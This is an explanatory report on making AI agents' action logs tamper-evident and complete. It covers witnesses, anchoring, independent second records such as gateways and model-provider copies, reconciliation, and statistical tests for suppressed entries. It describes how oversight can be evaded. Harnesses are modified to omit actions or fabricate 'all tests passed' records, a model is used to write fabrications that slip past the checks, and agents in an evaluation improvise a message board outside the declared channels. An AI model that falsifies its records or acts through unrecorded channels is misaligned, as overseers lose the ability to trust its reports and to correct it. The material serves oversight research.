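Checkpoints also expose truncation. An operator who has signed a checkpoint for eight entries can't later claim that the log never had more than six. But the overseer must have received that checkpoint and must ask for proofs. Crosby and Wallach assume that the machine keeping the log is completely untrustworthy and that at least one auditor is honest. If the operator knows that nobody will check an entry, they can change it without being caught. Crosby and Wallach therefore require whoever adds an entry to pass the new checkpoint to the auditors immediately.

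An operator may also have good reasons to delete old entries. Crosby and Wallach extend the tree so that the operator can remove entries under an agreed rule and prove that they removed nothing else. The law firm could use this to delete routine file listings after a year and keep every outside email.

### Forks

Suppose the operator keeps two versions of the log that share the first four entries. Version A has all eight entries, and version B has seven because it omits the email. The operator shows version A to the firm's security team and version B to an outside auditor, and signs the checkpoints of both with the real key.

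Neither reader can detect this alone. The auditor can ask for any inclusion or consistency proof and will receive a valid one, because version B does contain those entries and new entries have only been added to the end.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can get around the auditing in their standard by showing different views to different readers, so they say that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party. PunkGo has the same gap. Zhang notes that a full defence requires readers to compare roots outside the system, and that PunkGo doesn't defend against anyone with full control of the machine.

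Two readers can expose the fork by comparing checkpoints from after the split. If the checkpoints give the same length but different roots, the readers have two contradictory statements signed with one key, which anyone can verify. If the lengths differ, the readers can ask for a consistency proof from seven entries to eight, which the operator can't produce. To hide the fork, the operator has to keep the two readers from ever comparing checkpoints. To make that harder, Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors exchange checkpoints regularly or that the operator publish them where everyone can see them.

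### What a witness does

A witness makes this comparison for readers. transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* says that a witness signs a new checkpoint only after verifying that it is consistent with the ones it signed before. *tlog witness*, a specification for witnesses, requires a witness to remember only the latest checkpoint it has verified for each log. The witness doesn't need to see any entries, so a law firm could use one without disclosing its clients' affairs.

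Suppose a witness has signed the checkpoint for version A at six entries, and the operator then submits the checkpoint for version B at seven. The operator would have to prove that version B starts with the same six entries, but can't because the fifth is different, so the witness refuses to sign. If the auditor accepts only checkpoints with the witness's signature, the auditor will reject version B.

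A single witness might collude with the operator, so readers can require signatures from several. If there are five witnesses and readers accept any two signatures, the operator can have one pair sign one version of the log and another pair sign a different version. If readers require three, any two groups of signers share at least one witness, and an honest witness won't sign both versions. If one of the five might be dishonest, readers need four signatures.

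An operator can also hide recent entries by showing readers an old checkpoint with genuine signatures. The format in *tlog cosignature* includes the time each witness signed, so readers can reject a checkpoint that is too old.

Witnesses need storage that survives a crash, just as recorders do. *Split-Trust*, a guide to running a group of witnesses, describes software that keeps its records only in memory unless the operator adds a database. After a restart, a witness without a database has no record of any log and would accept an old checkpoint as the first one it has seen.

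Public witness networks exist in 2026, but they are still young. In April, transparency.dev listed witnesses that Google's TrustFabric team ran for staging, the final testing before full service. The team was still preparing its production witness. Operators can apply to have their logs witnessed at a shared site, witness-network.org. In June, *Certificate Transparency*, from the Swiss network operator IPng Networks, listed one testing and one staging witness. The company promises to support the testing witness until December 2029 and limits it to ten requests a second. If that limit covers all logs together, the witness could handle about 600 logs that each submit a checkpoint every minute.

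Developers have begun to design agent and local logs around witnesses. Mih (2026) proposes a standard format for logs that an operator keeps locally, with signed checkpoints sent to outside witnesses. Kuan hopes to fund his agent logger by selling a witness service, which would store the number of records and the hash at the head of the chain. According to Help Net Security, a witness run by the operator can reassure the operator but proves nothing to a customer. Kuan said most of the logger's users so far were engineers and security researchers trying it out.

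### Whom the overseer has to trust

Witnesses are one of several ways to put a checkpoint beyond the operator's reach. Each asks the overseer to trust somebody or something else:

| Remedy | What the overseer has to trust | Does it expose a fork? |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | Enough witnesses to be honest and keep their records | Yes, if readers require enough signatures |
| Transparency log run by another organisation | That organisation, unless witnesses check its log | Only if it shows every reader the same log |
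| Timestamping service | The service's clock and signing key | No |
| Public blockchain | The chain to stay available and keep its old blocks | Yes, if readers know which account to check |
| Trusted hardware counter | The manufacturer and the chip's physical protection | Yes, if readers know which chip to check |

A timestamping service signs a statement that a fingerprint existed at a certain time. This stops the operator from rewriting March's log in April undetected, because the new version would have no timestamp from March. But the service will stamp any fingerprint it receives, so an operator who prepares two versions of the log in March can get valid timestamps for both.

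With a public blockchain, everyone can see the same list of fingerprints. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the options they compared, only a public blockchain works when the two sides of a dispute haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. But readers still have to learn from the operator which account posts the fingerprints. Otherwise, the operator could use a second account to post fingerprints for a second version of the log. Under the researchers' rule, if one account posts two fingerprints for the same period, the first counts and the second is evidence of misconduct.

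Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend simpler methods for many cases. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and say that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when both sides already accept an auditor, as the law firm and its overseer probably do. However, Yavuz and colleagues cite research showing that insiders can defeat write-once storage devices because the devices rely on software and simple hardware switches.

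A trusted hardware counter prevents the operator from forking the log. Attested Append-Only Memory (A2M) puts a small append-only log inside a trusted component. TrInc, a simpler design from 2009, needs only a signing key and a counter that never decreases. The chip signs a statement that ties a number, such as 5, to the hash of one entry, and never uses that number again. The operator can't get signatures for two different fifth entries without a second chip, so the overseer has to know which chip belongs to the log.

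These devices were designed for groups of computers that must agree even when some of them send false messages. Zhang reports that A2M lets such a group work with up to half its members faulty, compared with a third in the standard design, but reduces performance by about 4%. Yavuz and colleagues object that an operator can't assume every machine has tamper-resistant hardware, or that the hardware has no bugs.

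### The Agent Flight Recorder's tamper tests

The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, the Agent Flight Recorder, combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and a public blockchain:

1. The recorder writes each event with the hash of the previous one.
2. After every 100 events, it seals the batch by building a Merkle tree with root *M*ₜ.
3. It links the batch to the one before by computing *R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁).
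4. It posts *R*ₜ on the blockchain, a step the researchers call anchoring.

If somebody removes a whole batch, the next batch's link no longer matches. The recorder can also encrypt the details of each event with a separate key and store them elsewhere, so that the chain and trees contain only hashes and basic facts such as the tool's name. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand then receives three keys. If the stored details are lost, the hashes can't restore them.

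The researchers tested the design on a simulated log of 10,000 events. They edited, deleted, reordered or forked events at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the very end. The table shows the share of attacks that the verifier caught:

| Attack | Hash chain only | Chain and sealed batches | Chain, batches and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 90% | 100% | 100% |
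| Reorder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. A log without hashes exposed none of the attacks. The hash chain missed only those on the last event, one position in ten, because no later event contained its hash.

The 90% figure depends on which positions the researchers chose, so an overseer shouldn't expect the same rate. If they had edited events at random, the chain would have caught 99.99% of the changes, since only one event in 10,000 comes last. But an intruder who wants to hide what they have just done will target the end of the log. The edits and deletions also left the later hashes unchanged. Someone who recomputed those hashes would have passed the chain's check at all ten positions.

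The 100% figures for sealed batches depend on two conditions. The first is that the batch is complete. The log's 10,000 events filled exactly 100 batches, so every event was in a sealed batch. If the log had stopped at 10,050 events, the chain alone would have protected the last 50. At one event per second, an intruder could find up to 99 seconds of events outside any sealed batch.

The second condition is that the intruder can't replace the sealed hashes. The verifier catches an edited event by comparing its hash with the one in the original tree, but an intruder who controls the machine can rebuild the tree as easily as the chain. The original root therefore has to be on the blockchain or on another machine. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that detecting entries cut from the end of the log after a takeover requires a copy stored elsewhere. A copy is also needed to see what a deleted batch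 contained, since an anchored root can reveal only that the batch existed.

To test fork detection, the researchers had a second recorder write a different continuation of the log, then compared its roots with those the first recorder had anchored. The roots differed at all ten positions. Two different logs almost never have the same root, so this result mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

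Anchoring exposes a fork only after the operator has posted a root. Until then, an operator with two versions of the log can delay choosing which one to make official. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that an outside party monitor whether roots appear on schedule. An overseer should treat a late root like a late beacon and ask why it hasn't arrived.

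## Does an untampered log show that every action was recorded?

Hash chains, Merkle trees and witnesses protect entries only after the recorder has written them. Suppose the law firm's agent emails its summary outside the firm, and the harness carries out the call but never logs it. The next action, opening the fee file, becomes entry 5 and contains the hash of entry 4. The finished log has seven entries, and it passes every check that the overseer can run on it:

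| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Sequence numbers | They run from 1 to 7 without a gap |
| Hash chain | Every entry contains the hash of the one before it |
| Signatures | All seven are valid |
| Beacon | The highest number issued is 7, and the collector holds entry 7 |
| Witness | Its latest checkpoint has the same length and root as the log |

This log has integrity but isn't complete, because the email isn't there.

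### Logs that are incomplete from the start

Dai and colleagues tested this with aider, an open-source harness for programming tasks. They added a hash chain to aider's log, then modified the harness to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply, and in another 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, claiming that every test had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. This is expected, because a hash chain covers whatever the harness writes, but operators do offer signed and chained logs as audit trails for their agents.

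Unmodified harnesses also leave tool calls out of their records. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends more, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument that it doesn't accept. With GPT-5.5 as the model, 19 of 28 runs had calls missing from their records. In total, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) were missing. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of these because they came in groups and 14 because of an argument, and the researchers couldn't explain the other two.

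SWE-agent didn't carry out the calls it rejected, so leaving them out of the log is a milder fault than leaving out an email. An overseer who only wants to know what the agent changed loses little. But if one of the three calls would have deleted a client's files, an overseer would probably want to know that the agent had tried.

The omissions also depended on the model. The researchers checked every run and found misleading SWE-agent records in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. An operator who has tested a harness's log with one model therefore can't assume it will be as complete with another. Across all five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

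An overseer usually has nothing to compare the log with. Dai and colleagues searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. They found none. The closest were append-only logs in three frameworks, one of them with a checksum, but each of these logs is written by the framework itself.

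A language model read the code for this audit and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and also found no outside record. Of these sixteen verdicts, people rechecked only the one on which the models disagreed, and confirmed that aider keeps no outside record. Two people also rechecked 33 of the audit's verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26, one short of the researchers' 80% minimum, so the researchers draw no conclusions from those properties. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, and four of the sixteen projects were nearly dormant.

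### Two histories with the same log

Checking the same log more carefully can't make up for the lack of a second record. Zhao and colleagues prove this for claims that every action in some scope met a policy. Their example policy covers emails with attachments that an agent sends outside its firm. Before the agent sends each email, a person must approve a grant for it, which is a permission from the firm's authorization server that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash.

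The proof keeps the researchers' assumptions that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its records but never invents any, and that an independent writer, such as the mail gateway, is accurate and outside the audited party's control. A world is one possible history of the period, including all the records from it. A rule takes some of the records and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". It is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

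Suppose a rule reads only the agent's own log:

1. In world 1, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, each with a valid grant. The claim is true.
2. In world 2, the agent also sends email *c* without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The claim is false.
3. The log is identical in both worlds, so the rule gives the same answer in both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in world 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in world 1, so a sound rule must answer "undecidable".

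The proof about a silenced gateway recorder had the same form, but the overseer in that case could sometimes get around the result by waiting, if messages had a maximum delay. Waiting doesn't help here because no entry for email *c* exists. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help either, because they cover only the entries that the audited party submits.

A second record has to cover every way the agent could break the policy. Zhao and colleagues show that a rule can never return "supported" if, in every world, the agent could commit another violation without changing the independent records the rule uses. For example, a mail gateway that records most of the firm's email isn't enough if the agent can send email that bypasses it.

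The claim is much easier to refute than to support. In the researchers' constructed case, the agent emails a file to a press address on 6 March. Its log entry for the email includes a confirmation from the chat interface but no grant. The gateway records the delivery of a file with the same hash, and the authorization server's log contains no grant that covers it. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the claim for the whole of March, even if every other record is lost. To support the claim, the overseer would have to match every email in March to a grant and also show that the agent sent no other emails that month.

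So even the refutation needs one complete record, because the violation is a missing grant. If the server has lost its log for that hour, the grant may have existed, and the verdict on the email is "undecidable". The refutation also assumes that the agent's log contains no invented entries. The gateway shows which account sent the email, but only the agent's own entry shows that the agent was using that account. If somebody could add entries to the agent's log, they could make the agent appear to have sent an email that a colleague sent.

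Financial auditors test samples and give reasonable assurance instead of proof, so they might consider this standard too high. Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave sampling out of their model. If an overseer compared the agent's log with the gateway's on ten random days and found no omissions, that would be some evidence about the rest of the month, provided that the agent's team couldn't predict the days. The comparison depends on the gateway's log, because checks on the agent's log alone would give the same results whether or not it omitted actions, however many days they covered.

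### Comparing the agent's log with the gateway's

Reconciliation is the comparison of two independent records in both directions to find what either one lacks. In the same constructed case, the gateway recorded four emails with attachments from the agent's account to outside addresses, but the agent's log has only three. An overseer could reconcile the two records like this:

1. **Set the same scope for both.** Each list should cover emails with attachments from the agent's account to outside addresses between 1 and 31 March. If the clocks differ, an email sent near midnight on the last day may count as March in one list and April in the other.
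2. **Get each record from the people who keep it.** If the agent's team supplied the gateway's log, it could remove the fourth email first.
3. **Check that each record covers the whole period.** A gateway log that starts on 3 March can't show what the agent sent on 2 March.
4. **Match the entries.** The best way is by a correlation identifier, a label that both systems record for the same email. Without one, the overseer can use the recipient, the attachment's hash and the time. The agent logged the first email at 10:02:14 and the gateway logged it at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and hash.
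5. **Use each entry only once.** If the agent sent the same file to the same person twice, the log should have two entries.
6. **List the gateway's unmatched emails.** The agent's log may have omitted these.
7. **List the log's unmatched entries.** Somebody may have invented these, or the gateway may have refused to deliver the emails.

Comparing only the totals can miss errors. If the agent's log omitted one real email and included one that the agent never sent, both lists would still contain four emails.

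With the authorization server as a third record, the four emails come out like this:

| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Entry names a grant | A person approved a grant for this recipient and file | Met the policy |
| Second | Entry has only a chat confirmation | No grant, and the log is complete | Violated the policy |
| Third | Entry names no grant and has no correlation identifier | The log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
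| Fourth | No entry | No matching grant | Undecidable |

The fourth email has neither an entry nor a grant, but it violates the policy only if the agent sent it. The gateway's record doesn't show whether it did, because it identifies only the account, which the agent shares with people at the firm. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gateway should also record which program sent each message. The firm could go further and give the agent an account that no person uses, although emails from somebody who stole its password would still appear to come from the agent.

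An overseer should also be careful about what "no entry" means. Wu, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three versions of the claim:

- The overseer found no record in the material they retrieved.
- No record exists anywhere in the material available to them.
- No record reached them by the deadline.

Failing to find a record may reflect only a poor search. Concluding that no record exists requires grounds for thinking the search covered every place the record could be. Concluding that the record did not arrive on time requires a history of what arrived and when, because it may have arrived on time and then been deleted under a retention rule.

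Some records are also absent for good reason. If the firm's policy blocked an email, a complete log will have no delivery record for it. The overseer therefore needs a list of the records that should exist, and can't build it from the records that arrived, because that list would omit any action that left no entry.

### A second record kept outside the harness

A mail gateway covers only email. Dai and colleagues built a broader second record, which they call a ledger, using two programs that the harness doesn't control. The harness has to call the model, so one program, a proxy, logs every request and reply. The harness also has to act on the machine, so the other program logs every process that starts and every file that changes.

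To compare the ledger with the harness's own record, a script splits the record into units. A unit is a piece of the model's text, the arguments of a tool call or the output of a tool. Units that appear only in the ledger are omissions from the record, and units that appear only in the record are fabrications or altered entries. Each record format needs its own rule of 15 to 26 lines, and exemptions for text that the harness is supposed to write itself, such as an error message.

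For most of the tests, the researchers made a copy of each record and removed, changed or added one unit:

| Records | Alterations found | Unaltered records that the reverse check flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider, modified to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| The runs on which the researchers developed the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| New runs in five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
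| Runs made after the rules were final, three formats | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Runs made after the rules were final, the other two formats | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The 64 of 66 is the most convincing result, because the researchers had saved the final rules and exemptions in their code repository before the first of these runs. The single false alarm on the 115 new records is less impressive, since the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the check flagged 37. The 52 of 56 also needs a qualification, because the original scoring script couldn't properly read one database format and found only three of its eight omissions. The researchers counted all eight after decoding the files.

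A check can avoid false alarms by being too lax to find anything. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger from a different task, and the check flagged all of them. The check for omissions also found SWE-agent's missing tool calls, which nobody had deliberately removed, in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but missed them in four others.

One of the two missed alterations changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run. The harness never sent that output back to the model, so the proxy had no copy. The programs monitoring the machine recorded whether each process ended with an error, but not what it printed. Among the 115 new records, the checks missed five fabrications and one omission. Three of the fabrications repeated text already in the ledger, and the other two were in parts of the record the rules didn't cover.

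Someone who knew the rules could exploit these weaknesses. The researchers gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add a fabrication to each of 100 records without the checks catching it. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded, because the checks tested only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger, not how many times. A stricter version that lets each ledger entry account for only one unit caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

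A harness may also give the model the same false information that it writes in the log. In another experiment, a modified harness changed failing test results to passing ones before the model received them. The false results then appeared in the proxy's half of the ledger, because they were part of the next request to the model. But the other half had recorded that the test process ended with an error. This mismatch exposed the falsification in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, and there were no false alarms in 14 runs without falsified results.

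These tests used fourteen programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, and the researchers ran everything themselves. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents that work for days or act mainly through a browser or an email account. The design also depends on an honest operator, because whoever owns the ledger's database can rewrite it.

### Where to put the second writer

The best place for a second writer depends on which actions the overseer cares about and whom the overseer distrusts.

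**A gateway** records every action of one kind, such as outgoing email, and can also block actions. It misses whatever leaves by another route. If the agent can open a webmail site in a browser, it can send the summary without using the mail gateway, so the firm has to close the other routes too. In their later runs, Dai and colleagues put each harness in an isolated network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded. In their earlier setup, the harness inherited the password to the ledger's database and could have added false entries under the other writer's name, although none of the five harnesses did.

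In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) reviews several schemes in which a gateway or proxy signs a receipt for each of an agent's actions, and finds that the operator often controls the signing key. The people who run a gateway usually work for the same firm as the people who run the agent, so a manager in charge of both groups could have the agent's log and the gateway's receipts changed.

Moving the recorder closer to the agent makes this worse. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) rates the places where a control layer can intercept an agent's actions. Code inside the agent's software is rated highest, a gateway moderate, and a tool that receives reports afterwards lowest. Wang works for a company that develops such a layer, and the ratings describe designs rather than measured performance. They also cover control but not the recorder's independence. Code inside the agent's software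 may have access to every tool call, but anyone who can change that software can change the code.

**The operating system** can record every program that starts, every file that changes and every network connection that opens. If one shell command starts a script that sends fifty emails, the harness may log one command, but the operating system can log fifty connections. If a connection is encrypted, the operating system can usually record the destination but not the message. It also can't record what happens on other machines, such as a mail service sending the summary the next day at the agent's request. Sardianos and colleagues add that agents influence one another through ordinary text, which this kind of recording can't trace.

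Anyone with administrator rights on the machine can switch the recording off, and the operator normally has those rights. This is true of PunkGo, the program that records an agent's actions in a Merkle tree. Figuera points out that it suits an owner who controls the hardware, but not one whose agent runs on somebody else's hardware.

**The receiving service** is harder for the operator to influence. Under Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service that the agent calls writes the record:

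1. The agent presents a signed authorization token, which contains its owner's public encryption key. The agent can't substitute another key without invalidating the signature.
2. The service carries out the request or refuses it, and writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a transparency log.
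4. The owner searches the log for receipts under the hash of the token, then checks and decrypts them.

The operator can't forge a receipt without the service's key. But the agent can avoid leaving one by using a service that doesn't take part, or no service at all, and the owner can't distinguish this from an idle agent. An agent that obtained a second token would leave its receipts under a hash that the owner might not know to search for. Unless the service adds more, a receipt contains only hashes, so the owner can use it to confirm an email they already have a copy of, but not to read one they don't have.

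A service could collude with the operator and sign false receipts. The company that runs the transparency log could also withhold some receipts. If it returned ten out of twenty, all ten would pass their checks. The biggest obstacle is that services have little reason to sign receipts for other people's agents. Figuera reports that none did in 2026.

**The model provider** already receives every request that a harness sends to its model. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs in three formats. Every copy matched their ledger's copy exactly, so comparing the two would have shown if an operator had rewritten the ledger. For two other harnesses, which receive replies piece by piece, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of calls.

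These copies show what the model requested and what the harness sent it, but not what happened afterwards. They don't cover the actions of a script that keeps running after the model has finished, or calls the harness makes to another company's model. The provider isn't independent if it runs the agent itself, as OpenAI did in the July 2026 evaluation.

**Attested hardware** protects the recorder from the operator of its machine. Sardianos and colleagues propose, but haven't built, recorders that keep their signing keys inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter. Such a processor can also sign a statement of which program is running in it, so an overseer could check that the operator hasn't replaced the recorder with one that skips outside emails. But the operator still decides which traffic reaches the recorder, and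 can send an email around it. The overseer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's defences against someone with physical access.

| Second writer | What can bypass it | Who could collude with the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Any other route out of the network | The staff who run the gateway |
| Operating system | Actions on other machines, and the content of encrypted messages | The machine's administrators |
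| Receiving service | Services that don't issue receipts, and other tokens | The service, or whoever runs the receipt log |
| Model provider | Scripts, other models, and false reports to the model | The provider |
| Attested hardware | Traffic that the operator routes around it | The chip's manufacturer |

Adding writers helps most when different people control them. If the law firm's IT department runs both the mail gateway and the operating system's recorder, the overseer still depends on one department. Copies from the model provider would come from outside the firm, but they would show only that the model generated a request to send the email.

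### Does numbering turn omissions into gaps?

Sardianos and colleagues claim that their design, HANSARD, can prove a log complete as well as unaltered. It places recorders at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and the delegation of tasks. Each recorder numbers the events on its own channel, so an omission should leave a gap. Whether it does depends on how the email to the outside adviser goes missing:

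- The recorder gives the email number 5, and somebody later deletes the entry. The numbers jump from 4 to 6, and the overseer sees the gap.
- The agent sends the email through a channel that has no recorder. No recorder gives it a number, so there is no gap.
- The recorder handles the email but skips it, because the operator has tampered with the recorder. The next event gets number 5, and again there is no gap.

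The claim holds only in the first case. Numbering is still useful because it exposes any loss that happens after actions are numbered, but it doesn't show that every action received a number. The researchers acknowledge that an action on an unrecorded channel leaves no break in the sequence. They also acknowledge that one organisation can't defeat a dishonest recorder within its own systems, and can only hope that the recorder's log will conflict with another organisation's.

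To deal with unrecorded channels, HANSARD requires the operator to publish a signed list, before the agents start, of which channels have recorders and which known channels don't. If an email later turns out to have gone through webmail, an investigator can check whether the operator had declared webmail unrecorded or had promised a record that is now missing. But the list can include only channels that somebody has thought of, and OpenAI's agents improvised their message board during the evaluation.

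## How can accidental loss be told from deliberate suppression?

A gap between entries 4 and 6 shows the overseer that entry 5 is missing, but not why. A busy network, a full disk and an intruder would all leave the same gap.

The simplest test is to ask the recorder to resend the missing entry. Suppose the network loses 0.1% of messages at random, and the overseer thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody would suppress an entry like this one. Accidental loss is ten times as likely as suppression, so after one failed delivery the chance of suppression is about 9%. If the recorder resends entry 5 and it fails to arrive again, the chance rises to about 99%, because the network would lose both copies only once in a million times, while somebody hiding the email would drop every copy.

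This calculation assumes that the two losses are independent. If half of all losses come from outages that outlast the second attempt, accidents will remove both copies about one time in 2,000, and the chance of suppression is only 17%. The overseer can check for an outage by looking at the other entries. If new entries keep arriving between failed attempts to deliver entry 5, an outage is a poor explanation.

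Some accidental faults stop the same entry every time. *Path-Quality Monitoring in the Presence of Adversaries* (Goldberg, Xiao and colleagues, 2008) describes routers that drop large packets but forward small ones, because two parts of a network have different limits on packet size. An entry that contains the whole text of an email could fail this way on every attempt while short test messages get through. Sending the entry in smaller pieces would test that explanation.

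### What the number of missing entries can show

If resending isn't possible, perhaps because the recorder has already deleted its copies, the overseer can look for patterns across the whole log. Suppose a log should have 10,000 entries and the network loses each one independently with probability 0.001. The overseer should expect 10 missing entries. The chance of 25 or more is about 0.00005, so a log with 25 missing entries needs another explanation.

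An intruder who deletes only entry 5 will typically raise the total number of gaps from 10 to 11. Random loss alone produces 11 or more gaps in about 42% of such logs, so no test of the total would reveal the deletion.

A test of the most important entries is more sensitive. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 entries record high-consequence actions, such as emails to outside addresses. The chance that at least two of them vanish at random is

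1 − 0.999⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.001 × 0.999⁴⁹ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.1%. But the chance that at least one vanishes is about 5%, so this test can't reveal a single deletion either.

These figures are only as good as the independence assumption. Congestion tends to remove several neighbouring messages at once. Suppose the average loss is still 0.1%, but every loss takes ten consecutive entries, and the high-consequence entries come in adjacent pairs, as when an agent opens a confidential file and then emails it:

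| What the overseer finds | Probability with independent losses | Probability with bursts of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or more entries missing | 42% | 26% |
| 25 or more entries missing | 0.005% | 8% |
| At least one of the 50 missing | 5% | 3% |
| At least two of the 50 missing | 0.1% | 2% |

When entries are lost in bursts, 25 missing entries are about 1,700 times as likely as under the simple calculation, and an overseer who treated them as proof of tampering would often be wrong.

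The overseer also has to decide which entries count as high-consequence before looking at the gaps, because almost any set of missing entries has something in common. An overseer who runs the two-or-more test on 1,000 logs with no deliberate suppression should expect about one false alarm.

The overseer first has to know what kind of entry is missing. The recorder could include a count for each kind in its beacons, for example "eight entries issued, one of them an outside email". A second record, such as the mail gateway's, could also show this. Labelling the outside of each entry would be simpler, but an attacker could use the labels to choose what to drop.

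### How to tell a malicious router from a busy one

Network engineers have studied the same problem in routers, which forward packets across a network. A router holds packets in a queue while its outgoing link is busy, and drops new ones when the queue is full. An attacker who takes over a router can therefore drop selected packets and make the losses look like congestion.

Early detection systems treated any loss rate above a fixed limit as malicious. Mızrak, Savage and Marzullo (2009), in *Detecting Malicious Packet Losses*, argue that no limit works well. The limit has to be high enough to allow for the worst ordinary congestion, and an attacker can then drop that many packets without raising an alarm. In one of their trials, the router lost 2.1% of packets while behaving properly and only 1.7% while attacking, so no fixed limit could have picked out the attack.

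Their method predicts when the queue should have been full:

1. The routers that send packets into the suspect router report each packet's fingerprint, size and time of arrival in the queue.
2. The next router along reports which packets came out, and when.
3. That next router uses the reports to simulate the queue.
4. If a packet went in but didn't come out, the router checks whether the simulated queue had room for it. If it did, congestion can't explain the loss.

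Small differences between clocks make the simulated queue slightly inaccurate, so the method gives a level of confidence. For a packet of size *s*, it calculates

*z* = (*q*ₘₐₓ − *q* − *s* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *q*ₘₐₓ is the queue's capacity, *q* is its predicted length, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the prediction error. The confidence is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *z*. In the trials, the capacity was 75,000 bytes, *μ* was zero and *σ* was 1,750 bytes, and the researchers set the alarm at 99.9%.

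If the router drops a 1,500-byte packet when the queue is 90% full, the queue could have taken the packet with 6,000 bytes to spare. That gives *z* = 3.4 and a confidence of 99.97%, which is enough for an alarm. At 95% full, it would have had only 2,250 bytes to spare, so *z* = 1.3 and the confidence is 90%. To catch attacks that drop packets when the queue is nearly full, a further test averages over all the packets dropped in a period. With *n* packets, the error shrinks by a factor of √*n*, so several weak signals can together be enough for an alarm.

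The trials matched this arithmetic. When the router dropped packets from two chosen file transfers only while the queue was at least 90% full, single losses raised the alarm. When it dropped them only while the queue was at least 95% full, only the averaged test raised the alarm. The attacked transfers still lost more than 35% of their bandwidth, although the router had dropped few extra packets. In another trial, the router dropped five requests to open a connection. The method detected four and missed the other because the queue was almost full at the time.

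When there was no attack, more than an hour of heavy traffic produced about 16,000 congestion losses and ten false alarms. That is a good result, but it comes from a small test network whose queues the researchers had configured themselves.

Mızrak and his co-authors also tested routers that start dropping packets at random before the queue is full, as a signal to senders to slow down. When such a router dropped an extra 5% of packets from chosen transfers, a test of the overall pattern of losses did not detect the attack, but a test of how the losses were divided among transfers did. This is a reason to test the 50 high-consequence entries separately from the log as a whole.

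The method requires neighbouring routers to share keys, and the researchers kept the routers' clocks within half a millisecond of one another. Each router stores 8 bytes for every packet, and exchanging these records adds about 1% to the traffic. Everyone must know the speed of each link and the size of each queue, and the method assumes that no two adjacent routers are compromised. A packet lost to faulty memory would look like an attack, because the queue had room for it.

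An overseer could test whether overflow explains a missing log entry by checking how full the queue was when the entry disappeared. OpenTelemetry's library, for instance, drops records when its queue reaches 2,048. If the queue held only 40 records when entry 5 disappeared, overflow didn't cause the loss. The overseer shouldn't rely on the suspected program for the queue size, because that program could falsely report a full queue. For a relay, the overseer can estimate the queue size by comparing what the recorder sent with what the collector received.

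### Measuring loss without asking why

Goldberg and colleagues deliberately don't try to determine why packets are lost. In their design, a sender wants to know whether a path is losing too many packets, even if somebody on the path is trying to hide the losses. If it is, the sender chooses another path, whether congestion or an attack caused the losses.

Ordinary measurements are easy to fool. If the sender uses special test packets, an attacker can deliver those and drop the rest. If the receiver only counts packets, the attacker can replace each dropped packet with a meaningless one. The researchers' sampling protocol avoids both problems with a secret key that the sender and receiver share:

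1. The key selects a small fraction of ordinary packets as probes. Nobody without the key can tell which ones they are.
2. The sender stores a short code for each probe.
3. The receiver uses the same key to recognise the probes that arrive, and returns the matching codes.
4. The sender raises an alarm if too many codes fail to come back.

Suppose the sender wants an alarm when the path fails to deliver 1% of packets, but not when it fails to deliver 0.5%, with at most a 1% chance of error either way. This takes about 7,500 probes, and the sender should raise the alarm if more than 53 go unanswered. For 10 million packets, the protocol samples fewer than one in a thousand and needs about 90 kilobytes of storage.

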